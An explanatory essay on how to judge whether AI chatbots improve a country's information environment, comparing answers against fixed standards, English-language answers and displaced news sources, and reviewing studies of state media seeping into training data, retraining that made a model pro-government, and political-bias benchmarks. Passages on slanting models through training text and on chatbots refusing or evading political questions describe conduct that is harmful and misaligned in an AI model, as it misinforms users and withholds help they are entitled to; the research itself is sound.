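# Choosing the Baseline When Judging Whether an AI Improves a Country's Information Environment

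## The question, the terms and a worked example

People in many countries now ask AI chatbots about politics and the news. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write replies. Researchers, governments and journalists want to know whether using chatbots this way leaves a country better or worse informed. They have compared chatbots' answers with a fixed standard of accuracy or balance, with the same model's answers in English, and with the television, newspapers and search results that people would otherwise have used. The baseline is what the answers are compared with. The choice of baseline matters because the same answer can fall below the fixed standard and be worse than the English answer, but still be better than the evening news.

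Suppose police in a country with a controlled press have fired on a protest, and a user there asks a chatbot in the national language what happened. The answer gives the date, the square and the interior ministry's death toll. It leaves out the higher count from hospital staff and a video that clearly shows the crowd was unarmed. The answer to the same question in English includes both. State television that evening carried the ministry's statement and little else. One observer could fairly call the chatbot's answer to the user slanted, while another could call it the best account this user was ever likely to see.

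Slant here means a consistent lean towards one side, such as a government, through selection, wording or error. A single answer cannot establish slant, because language models vary their replies from one attempt to the next. Establishing it requires many questions and some idea of where the lean might come from.

### Where the answer comes from

A developer first trains the model on text, mostly from the web, by adjusting it until it predicts that text well. The trained model is a compressed summary of the text, so some information is lost. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in 2026 describes this as a statistical trade-off, in which a model that does well on average does worse in rare situations and on matters that concern groups with little presence in the training text. The essay also describes a language model as a link between its users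 and the people who wrote that text. In a country with a controlled press, many of those writers had an editor who answered to the government. If censors kept the hospital's count out of every local newspaper, a model has little text from which to learn it.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, used this method for China. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial developers might have filtered out such material, so the team also gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases.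 The models completed them correctly 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text.

The team then took an open model, Llama 2, and trained it further on state-coordinated articles. With as few as 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when the researchers compared it with the original in Chinese. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's account for general readers in Good Authority, gives an example in which the original model described China as an autocracy and the retrained model replied that "China is a democratic country". The researchers caution that documents used late in training have more influence than earlier ones, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a commercial product. The result fits their wider finding that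 models tend to favour governments more in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

A model trained only on text makes a poor assistant, so developers tune it further with sample conversations and ratings of its answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias enters during this tuning. They tested seven open models, each before and after tuning, on short scenarios about pairs of countries. In one, a country shoots down another's military aircraft, and the model has to pick which side acted more justifiably. On their scale, zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before tuning, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 afterwards, equivalent to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

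Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. With only seven models, that count could easily be chance, though a test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives stronger support. The paper's title still overstates its evidence. The models were small, the test forced a choice between two countries, and Bladon and Bent concede that an untuned model may hold preferences that such a test does not reveal. Asking who was right in an airspace dispute also differs from asking what one's own police did last week. The most likely reading of the two studies together is that slant can enter at either stage, in proportions that vary by model.

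Governments can also require it. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, with mixed success.

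For something as recent as the protest, though, search may matter more than training. A model whose training ended in spring contains nothing about a shooting in autumn, but many chatbots search the web before they reply. The answer then depends on what the search finds, so a government that floods the national-language web within hours of a shooting can affect it without changing the model. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* is an August 2026 report on a trial with the ratings company NewsGuard. According to the report, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. In the trial, state-aligned sites turned up more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to correct a false story than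 in those where it succeeded. That is a correlation over a few dozen questions, but it is consistent with Wack's finding.

The last ingredient is the developer's standing instructions, hidden text sent to the model with every question. They might tell the model to set out several positions on a disputed subject, or to decline some subjects. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that developers replace large models only at intervals because training them is so expensive, but can rewrite these instructions quickly. An answer about the protest could therefore change overnight without a new model or an announcement.

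An outsider who sees only the finished answer can seldom tell which of these stages produced the omission. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* illustrates the difficulty by describing how the region where a developer works simultaneously affects its choice of training text, the languages its model supports and its moderation policies. The cause makes no difference when judging the answer against a baseline, because the hospital's count is missing either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to restore the count.

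### What it would mean to improve an information environment

A country's information environment consists of all the sources from which people there can learn about public affairs, and how people use them. Older definitions counted only the supply of news. Van Aelst, Strömbäck and colleagues (2017), in *Political communication in a high-choice media environment*, added demand, arguing that people with hundreds of channels and websites can avoid political news altogether, and that outlets then adjust what they offer to what audiences want. Their review deals with rich democracies, where the worry is that citizens will choose entertainment. In a country with a controlled press, supply is the more obvious problem, but demand still matters, because an exile news site with superb reporting does little for a public that mostly does not read it.

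"Improve" is the vaguer word. A useful starting point is the *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024), a policy standard from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. It describes a healthy information environment as one that promotes "access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based, and plural information sources". It also defines public interest media partly by their editorial independence, and lists affordable internet connections among the things that make the rest possible. Together, these passages give "improve" four separate meanings: accuracy, range of views, independence from those in power, and reach.

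In the protest case, an answer is accurate if it gets the deaths and the order of events right and includes what is important. Range of views refers to whose accounts the user meets, and an answer could be correct in every sentence while drawing only on the ministry. Independence depends on who could have altered the answer. State-controlled media are outlets whose editorial line a government sets, and even when they report truthfully, they do so only because the government allows it. "State-funded" is a poor substitute for "state-controlled" because it also covers publicly funded broadcasters with independent editors. Reach is how many people get the information.

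An AI can improve one of these while making another worse. If people who used to read five newspapers with opposing views all move to one chatbot, their knowledge of the facts may rise while the range of views they meet shrinks. A foreign chatbot may be hard for the local government to pressure, but its users then depend on a company abroad, and perhaps on that company's home government. An accuracy score doesn't measure any of these trade-offs. The example below still uses one because facts are easy to count, and the same arithmetic works for any of the other three once there is a way to measure it.

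### The three baselines

A neutral reference is a fixed standard for a good answer. It can be a list of established facts, an expert's model answer, or a rule such as equal treatment of opposed sides. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* used expert model answers in 15 countries. Specialists wrote or verified a paragraph on each topic, and a different group of experts then scored the chatbots' answers with those paragraphs at hand. This comparison shows how far an answer is from the standard, but not what else the user might have read.

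People who suspect that users of a national language get worse answers can use the English answer as a baseline. The language gap is the difference between a model's answers to the same question in the two languages. Measuring it holds the model constant and requires no panel of experts to decide what is true. But an English answer is not necessarily neutral. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers on the state-media study, compared nine current models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. A model that repeats official talking points in both would show hardly any language gap.

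The remaining baseline is the displaced sources, meaning whatever the user would have consulted without the AI, including no source at all. It rests on the idea of a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the thing being judged. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay from mid-2026, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on the alternative, and that a different alternative can change the effect's size or reverse its sign. Tappin compares this to medicine, where the same drug may look beneficial against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment.

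Tappin accepts that different purposes call for different counterfactuals. A developer deciding between two versions of a model should compare the two versions. But to learn how chatbots affect individuals and society, researchers should compare chatbot use with what people would otherwise have been doing. This argument is persuasive partly because the alternatives were never free of bias. Wack, referring to older search tools, told NPR that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs". The drawback is that nobody can observe this counterfactual. Researchers can easily consult a list of facts or get the chatbot's answer in English, but they have to estimate what a million people would have read on a given day in a world without chatbots.

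### The arithmetic

Each of the comparisons has the same form. Let A be the score of the AI's answer and R the score of the baseline. The gap is

G = A − R

and a positive gap means that the AI's answer is the better of the two. For a neutral reference or an English answer, R is a single number. For displaced sources it is an average over everything that users would have turned to, weighted by how many would have turned to it:

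R = (share of users × score) for one source + (share × score) for the next, and so on through the list.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose independent investigators have established ten facts about the protest, and a researcher counts how many of the ten each source gives. The last two columns show two guesses about where the chatbot's users would otherwise have gone for information.

| Source | Facts given, out of 10 | Users it would have served: mostly television viewers | Users it would have served: mostly exile-site readers |
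|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer, national language | 6 | – | – |
| AI answer, English | 8 | – | – |
| State television | 2 | 70% | 20% |
| Domestic search engine | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Exile news site | 9 | 10% | 60% |

The gap is 6 − 10 = −4 against the neutral reference, which contains all ten facts, and 6 − 8 = −2 against the English answer. For displaced sources, using the television viewers' column, R is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.3, so the gap is 6 − 3.3 = +2.7. The answer omits four of the ten facts but still gives these viewers nearly twice as many as they would otherwise have had.

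If the chatbot and the other sources stay the same but 60% of users would have read the exile site, R becomes 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.8, and the gap becomes −0.8. With search held at 20%, the gap turns negative when the exile site's share reaches about 49%. Early users of a new technology are often unusual, so a researcher who generalises from them to the public could get the sign of the gap wrong.

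An average can also hide who gains and who loses. In the television-heavy case, the +2.7 averages television viewers who gain four facts each, search users who gain one, and exile-site readers who lose three. A government that wanted fewer people to read the exile site might be content with that result.

R also depends on how the researcher treats people who would have looked at nothing, and on how the researcher treats falsehoods, which a count of facts ignores. If half of those television viewers would have skipped the news that night, they score zero, R drops to 2.6 and the gap widens to +3.4. Now suppose that state television gives its two facts along with three false claims, and that the researcher subtracts the number of false claims from the number of facts. Television then scores −1, which is worse than the zero for watching nothing. Subtracting falsehoods may be the fairer way to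 count for a broadcaster that reports an armed mob where there was none.

### From a gap between texts to an effect on a country

All the gaps so far are between texts. Researchers find them by audit, a test that puts a set of questions to an AI system and scores the answers without involving users. Public discussion tends to treat the result as if it described a change in what a population believes. At least three steps separate an audit result from such a change.

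The +2.7 gap assumes that users drop their old source when they take up the chatbot. Some will, but others will keep it and use the chatbot too, which changes the result considerably. An exile-site reader who switches goes from nine facts to six, while one who uses both gets nine or ten, depending on the overlap. A television viewer who keeps watching while using the chatbot gets at least as many facts as one who stops. The gap is therefore about right if chatbots mostly replace people's old sources, but it understates the benefit if they mostly add to them, at least on a score that counts only the facts given.

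The next quantity is the belief effect, the change in what people know or think because they used one source instead of another. People may skim, forget or disbelieve what they read, and some already know the facts. Researchers usually measure the effect with an experiment that includes a control group, whose members do not get the treatment. What the control group does instead is the experiment's baseline. For example, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports British trials in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. Because the baseline was search, the result applies to users who would otherwise have searched, and only loosely to someone whose alternative was state television.

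The last term, the country effect, is the net change in a whole population's knowledge and beliefs, including effects on people who never use the AI. In the invented country, suppose that users replace their old sources completely, so that each meets 2.7 more facts than before, and that they remember a third of these, or 0.9 extra facts each. If 10% of citizens use the AI for such questions, the average gain across the population is 0.09 facts per citizen. (The 10% is plausible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the share of eligible voters who used chatbots for electoral information around the 2024 British election at 13%.) The same steps give a loss of just under 0.03 facts per citizen if we use the exile-site readers' column instead of the television viewers'.

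The calculation is crude, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that people remember the same proportion from every source, but a viewer may retain more from television pictures or refuse to believe an exile site at all. It also assumes no effect on the other 90% of citizens. Users may tell their neighbours what they learned, which would raise the figure. The exile site may lose readers, then donations, then reporters, which would lower it for everyone, including later chatbot users. Even so, the calculation helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that a chatbot that omits facts must leave the public worse informed. A headline that a chatbot "leaves out 40% of the facts" would be true in this country, but by the figures in the television viewers' column, the public would be slightly better informed than before.

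### Marginal risk, an earlier version of the argument

AI policy has seen a similar dispute before, over open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Critics feared that criminals and terrorists would use these models, and pointed to what the models could do, such as produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that much of this information was already on the public internet. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models, existing technologies such as web search, or some other relevant reference point. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records that an earlier policy brief had urged the same comparison.

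Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the added risk from open models. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences already in place. The next steps are to present evidence of added risk, estimate how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were insufficient on their own to show an increased risk.

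Existing harm in the baseline does not automatically excuse a new technology, in the debate over open models or in this one. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding security holes automatically, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but an open model tuned to a particular person let people with no skill produce them.

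The limits they list also carry over. The framework cannot weigh added risks against added benefits or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends the marginal comparison, but says that most evaluations fail to make it systematically. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because others can modify the model afterwards. With chatbots and news, both sides of the comparison change over time. Developers change the chatbots' answers, and as more people use chatbots, the older alternatives may decline until new chatbots are replacing earlier chatbots instead of other news sources.

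The two cases differ in one way that affects the calculation. A determined attacker will look for the best tool, so an analyst of misuse can learn a good deal from what is already available. Most people with a question about the news do not search that hard. In the invented country, anybody who could reach the exile site could read its nine facts. If availability set the baseline, R would be 9 and the chatbot would be three facts worse than the alternative. Based on what the users in the television viewers' column would have opened that evening, R is 3.3.

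## Judging answers against neutrality

In the invented protest, investigators had established ten facts, so a researcher only had to count how many an answer gave. Few real topics have such a list. People who think a chatbot should be neutral also disagree about what that means, which matters to developers and to any government that wants to require neutral AI by law. Some want a chatbot to treat opposing sides equally, some want it to follow the evidence whichever side that favours, and others want it to take no position.

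These standards can conflict on a single question about the protest. Suppose a user asks whether the crowd was armed when the police opened fire. An answer that treats the sides equally gives the ministry's claim of an armed mob the same space and respect as the protesters' denial. An answer that follows the evidence states that the crowd was unarmed, because the video clearly shows it, and adds that the ministry disputes this. An answer that takes no position says that accounts differ and suggests consulting several sources. A scorer who cares about evidence would pass only the second answer, while one who cares about equal treatment would mark it down for siding with the protesters.

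Many questions don't cause this conflict. No video can settle how much of a budget should go to schools, so an answer can describe what each side wants, report the relevant facts accurately and leave the choice to the user. The standards conflict when one side is wrong about a fact, and a government that controls the press can keep a false claim circulating for years.

### Equal treatment: the developers' tests

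AI developers have mostly measured equal treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposing positions, for example one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. The model answers each request separately, and a second model, the grader, compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused to help.

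In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% respectively, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

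In the same test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, and no other model did so more often. This is compatible with a score of 95%, because many of the requests were for one-sided work such as persuasive essays. But the test judges even-handedness across a pair of answers, and a user sees only one of them. If nearly everyone in a country has learned to phrase the question the government's way, a perfectly even-handed model could give nearly all of them the government's case. Two essays would also pass the test if they were equally thorough and equally false.

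Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and checked its even-handedness verdicts against those of other graders. GPT-5 agreed with them 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders therefore disagreed partly about whether evasion is neutral, which is also the issue in the dispute over the crowd.

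OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers one at a time. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, and refusing without good reason. It scores the answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones.

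Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so small differences near the bottom of the scale are hard to interpret. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often political answers are slanted. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

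Both tests focus on American politics. OpenAI also left web search out of its evaluation, which is a serious omission for an event as recent as the protest.

### Expert panels

*Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, from the Media and Journalism Research Center, extends beyond American politics and relies on human judgement. The Center chose two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries, such as caste in India and hate crimes in Spain. During 2025, its evaluators gave short, neutral requests to the free versions of eight chatbots, in English and in local languages. Using the experts' baseline paragraphs for reference, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Neutrality meant descriptive wording free of advocacy, and tone meant a style fit for professional use. Factuality covered names, dates, figures and causes, and balance covered whether the relevant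 people and views appeared and were treated fairly. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four.

That average lets high scores for neutrality and tone offset low scores for factuality and balance. An answer with 5 for neutrality and tone but 3 for factuality and balance averages 4, the same as an answer with 4 on every measure. Neutrality and tone scored high almost everywhere, but balance was weaker, with country averages as low as 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. On Romania's health system, the chatbots correctly described low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate coverage within the country. Such an answer doesn't sound partisan, but it gives a minister little reason to object.

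Differences between countries were modest. Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt all had overall averages above 4.10, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. Despite its controlled press, Egypt tied with Brazil for first place on factuality, at 4.38. To explain this, the Center points to decades of work by human rights groups and foreign reporters, which gave the models plenty to learn from, especially on the persecution of gay and transgender Egyptians. Egypt's score may also be high because the Center combined results across languages, so good English answers could have made up for worse Arabic ones.

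These country scores are also fragile. The published averages are all consistent with sixteen whole-number marks per country, one for each of eight chatbots on two topics. If they were calculated that way, the factuality gap between Egypt and Mexico, Romania or Colombia is a total of nine or ten points across sixteen answers. The topics differed between countries, and the scorers may have too, so one strict scorer could explain much of the gap. The broader pattern that chatbots describe institutions better than they describe abuses of power is more convincing because it recurred across countries and all eight chatbots.

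### Reference answers

When the facts are well enough established, researchers can check an answer against a reference instead of judging whether it seems balanced. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes how the BBC did this in early 2025. The BBC gave four chatbots its own news content, asked them questions about the news, and found that 19% of the answers introduced factual errors. Because the BBC's journalism was the reference, nobody had to decide what a balanced account would look like, but such a test cannot reveal anything the BBC itself missed.

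In 2026, the government-funded Institute of the Estonian Language released a benchmark that uses false claims as its reference. The institute worked with Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, to identify the main messages of Russian influence campaigns. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the benchmark tested 60 models without web search, asking them 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives in three languages. The questions were neutral, biased or manipulative. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means the answer repeated Russian talking points, and Propastop's experts checked its scoring.

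Anthropic's models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2. Trabucchi reports in *European AI and the propaganda test* that the French developer Mistral's model came 47th. According to BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian report on the benchmark, loaded questions sometimes doubled the likelihood of a propaganda-style answer. The 15-country panel used only neutral requests, so its results would not have shown this weakness.

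The benchmark tests whether a model follows the evidence only when that means rejecting Moscow's claims. A model could accept every mistaken claim by the Estonian government without losing marks. This is a reasonable design for a country that Russian campaigns target, but a high score shows resistance to one government's propaganda, and testing for a general lack of slant would require a wider benchmark. The results appear on the Institute of the Estonian Language's leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, whose data is public, so critics can at least inspect the scores behind the ranking.

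### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer can be fully neutral. They reason that being neutral means endorsing values such as tolerance, that the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that no one can confirm that an answer is neutral, because no one can fully discern intentions or be certain of consequences. They also note that AI models learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and that random variation can tilt a single answer even if a model's answers are balanced on average.

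They do not conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it:

- For a single answer, a model can refuse, reply with something related that avoids the question, present all reasonable views, or give a view and label its bias.
- Across a whole system, a developer can treat all users and topics alike, mirror each user's own leanings, or disclose the system's leanings.
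- Across the market, people can choose among many systems with different biases.

Each has a drawback. A model that avoids the schools question by stating that schools currently get 30% of the budget may seem to endorse 30%.

The argument for impossibility is persuasive about values but much weaker about facts. The number of people the police killed does not depend on anyone's politics. The point about consequences also proves less than it seems to, because researchers can estimate uncertain effects by experiment. The idea of approximation is a harder problem for Fisher and colleagues, because if there is no neutral point, it is unclear what an answer could be close to. The best reply is probably that a particular gap, such as the difference in quality between two opposed essays, can shrink without anyone first locating the centre. That is enough to justify paired-prompt tests, but not a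 single ranking of models, because a model can improve on one approximation while getting worse on another. For example, a model that refuses every political question treats all sides equally but gives users no help with those questions.

Fisher and colleagues also tested their scheme on four models from 2024 and 2025. For each type of question, they chose the treatment they thought right, a choice they call subjective, and measured how often the models followed it. They wanted direct answers to questions drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases. Whether this was overcautious or properly restrained depends on whether those rights are settled, and governments disagree about that.

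GPT-4o, which had also labelled the answers, came closest to the treatments the researchers wanted. When two people checked small samples of the labels, agreement was 75%. In Estonia, a Claude model was the judge and Claude models came first. These results do not prove favouritism, and in Anthropic's own test the Claude grader scored two competitors marginally above Claude. But such rankings would be easier to trust if the judge did not come from one of the competing developers.

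### Whose sides, and whose centre

A paired test needs two sides. The United States has two major parties, and OpenAI drew many of its topics from their platforms. Saudi Arabia has no legal parties, so it has no platforms to use. Elsewhere a government may allow several parties but ban its real opponents, and a researcher who paired the parties in parliament would then be comparing government loyalists with each other. Including the exiled opposition makes the test far more informative, although the government would call that choice partisan. Advice to present all "reasonable" views does not settle whom to include, since Fisher and colleagues note that John Rawls, the philosopher from whom they take the idea, left the word vague. The interpretation chosen might affect whether a minor party gets a sentence in an answer about Britain, but in an answer about a dictatorship it could affect whether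 the opposition appears at all.

Evaluators who use an expert reference don't need to find official sides. For Egypt's elections, the baselines in the 15-country study prominently featured the disqualification of candidates, the capture of the media and the imprisonment of challengers. Several chatbots called the elections tightly controlled, but some explained the means of control less clearly than others. Comparing their answers with the positions of any two legal Egyptian parties would probably not expose that weakness. Experts are probably the better option where opposition is banned, though whoever picks them makes the political judgement.

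The political centre also differs between countries. Tax-funded health care for everyone is common ground between Britain's main parties but a partisan cause in the United States, so the same sentence about it can be neutral in one country and slanted in the other. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones in every collection of training text they sampled. They tested their classifier partly on articles from American news outlets, and classifying documents by another country's standards might give different ratios. Even trained readers find political leaning hard to judge. Two who labelled documents for the study agreed closely about environmental policy (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about financial policy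 (0.48).

Public opinion could be used to define the centre. Metaxa and Engler describe a 2023 paper that compared models' responses with an American opinion poll and found larger gaps for some groups, including older and widowed people. In a country with a controlled press, however, the press partly shapes public opinion, so a model that matched public opinion would score well by repeating what viewers had learned from state television.

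A balanced answer can also misstate facts. Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, tested six models on seven well-documented facts about the war in Ukraine. When asked in Russian, Alice, Russia's most popular AI assistant, replied that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. A chatbot that gave this claim and the evidence of the killings equal space would be balanced but would seriously mislead its user. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call "both-sidesism".

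Metaxa and Engler argue that misinformation is more common in right-aligned political discourse, and cite research in which training models for truthfulness can make them lean left. If they are right, a test that required a model to correct each side equally often would penalise accuracy. The problem would probably be worse wherever one side owns the television stations. Researchers can reduce it by reporting equal treatment and factual accuracy as separate scores, so readers can see when a model gained one at the expense of the other.

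### What a fixed standard can and cannot establish

Despite these difficulties, a neutral reference has the great advantage of staying fixed when the surrounding media get worse. Suppose that state television in the invented country stops reporting even its two facts about the protest. Among the television-heavy users, the average score of the displaced sources drops from 3.3 to 1.9, and the chatbot's lead over them grows from 2.7 facts to 4.1. The chatbot has not changed, and it is still four facts short of the list of ten. If displaced sources were the only baseline, a government could make a chatbot look better by degrading its own broadcaster.

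Using a neutral reference also doesn't require knowing who uses a chatbot or what else they read. Anyone with a set of questions and a scoring guide can apply it repeatedly, even from outside a country where surveys would be dangerous or unreliable. Metaxa and Engler want researchers to do so every day or week, because developers change their systems without notice and nobody can go back and check what a chatbot would have answered last month. Their system, AI Watchman, queries models on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. The rise was gone a week later, so a single audit would probably have missed it. Metaxa and Engler caution that such readings cannot prove what caused the change.

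Monitoring on this scale is practical for a small country too. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a study in which NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga asked four AI applications 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election, in three languages over ten weeks. The researchers collected 18,263 answers, or about 28 per question for each application and language, which is enough to distinguish a consistent lean from a stray reply. However, chatbots increasingly remember their users and adapt to them, so a researcher's blank account may not get the answers that a long-standing user gets.

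A shortfall from the standard does not show that anyone was left worse informed, even if repeated audits find it. The error rate is 19% whether a person would otherwise have read the BBC's full article or nothing.

The reverse inference is just as unsafe. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a 15-country study, published scores only for chatbots, and none for human-authored sources such as newspapers, textbooks or news bulletins. The scores therefore do not establish its conclusion that free chatbots already provide a higher and more neutral floor of civic information than many human-authored sources, though this may well be true for Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

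## Judging answers against what the model says in English

A researcher can avoid most of the arguments about balance by using the chatbot's own English answer as the reference. In the invented country, this comparison gave a language gap of −2 facts.

When researchers have no list of facts to count, they often ask judges which of the two answers is more favorable to the government. Waight and colleagues used this comparison in their study of state media, first for China and then for 37 other countries.

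### How the comparison works

Suppose the national language is Vietnamese. The researchers ask the model the same question in Vietnamese and in English, then translate each answer into the other language so that the pair can be compared entirely in English or entirely in Vietnamese. A judge, who can be a person or another language model, picks the answer that reflects more positively on the government without knowing which one is the translation. Over many questions, the researchers count how often judges pick the answer that was originally in Vietnamese. If language made no difference, the share would be about 50%.

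This share measures how often one answer is kinder, but not by how much. Suppose the Vietnamese answer in each of 20 pairs contains one extra compliment to the government. Careful judges would pick it as kinder every time, for a score of 100%. Now suppose ten of the Vietnamese answers leave out a massacre and the other ten match the English ones exactly. Judges would pick all ten answers that omit the massacre and, by guessing, about five of the others, for a score of about 75%. The second set would mislead readers far more, despite its lower score.

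An answer that is more favorable to a government can also be more accurate. If the government has cut child deaths and only the Vietnamese answer mentions it, the English answer is the less accurate one. Comparing the two answers shows that they differ, but an evaluator needs outside facts to decide which is wrong.

### From state media to the model's answers

Comparing answers in different languages can't establish why they differ, so Waight and colleagues first looked for a way Chinese state media could have entered the models. They searched Chinese web text for matches with articles that the government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official study app. Matches were most common in documents about leaders and institutions, while documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate of 1.64%. This fits the government's known practice of scripting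 political news much more tightly than sports news.

For the memorisation test, the team chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished these articles from other Chinese web text. A phrase counted as memorised if a model supplied a near-copy of its missing half. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mainly passages that recur, so even completion rates of 3 to 10% are good evidence that the models met the phrases during training, though not that the phrases changed any answers.

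The added-training experiment compared copies of Llama 2 that were further trained on three different sets of Chinese text. The first set was scripted articles, the second was state-controlled but unscripted news matched to those articles by topic and date, and the third was ordinary web text. The model trained on scripted articles gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the model more favourable to the government, though less so. The scripts therefore had an effect beyond that of other Chinese news about similar events. But part of any gap between Chinese and English answers may come from Chinese text in general, including text that no official wrote.

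The extra training changed answers in Chinese the most. It also changed answers in English, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Japanese and Korean share some written characters with Chinese. Chinese state media can therefore affect English answers too, and to the extent they do, a comparison with English understates their influence.

One anonymous referee objected that a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda poorly represents a commercial one. The team replied that two of its three training sets were not scripted propaganda, but accepted that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training. It presented the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and used audits to look for the same pattern in commercial products.

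### The audits of China

In the first audit, nine research assistants who were fluent in Chinese and knew Chinese politics compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer originally written in Chinese as the more favourable. On 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing, which makes it unlikely that Chinese answers are simply more polite about everything. The team had registered its questions and design in advance, so it could not pick the questions that gave the best result.

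Human judges are slow, so the team used language models to judge a larger set of questions. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China than the English one 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For each company, the larger of the two models showed the wider gap. Questions about Britain and the United States produced no clear preference, but several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. Three assistants labelled a sample of the pairs by hand, and correcting for the judges' errors changed the results little.

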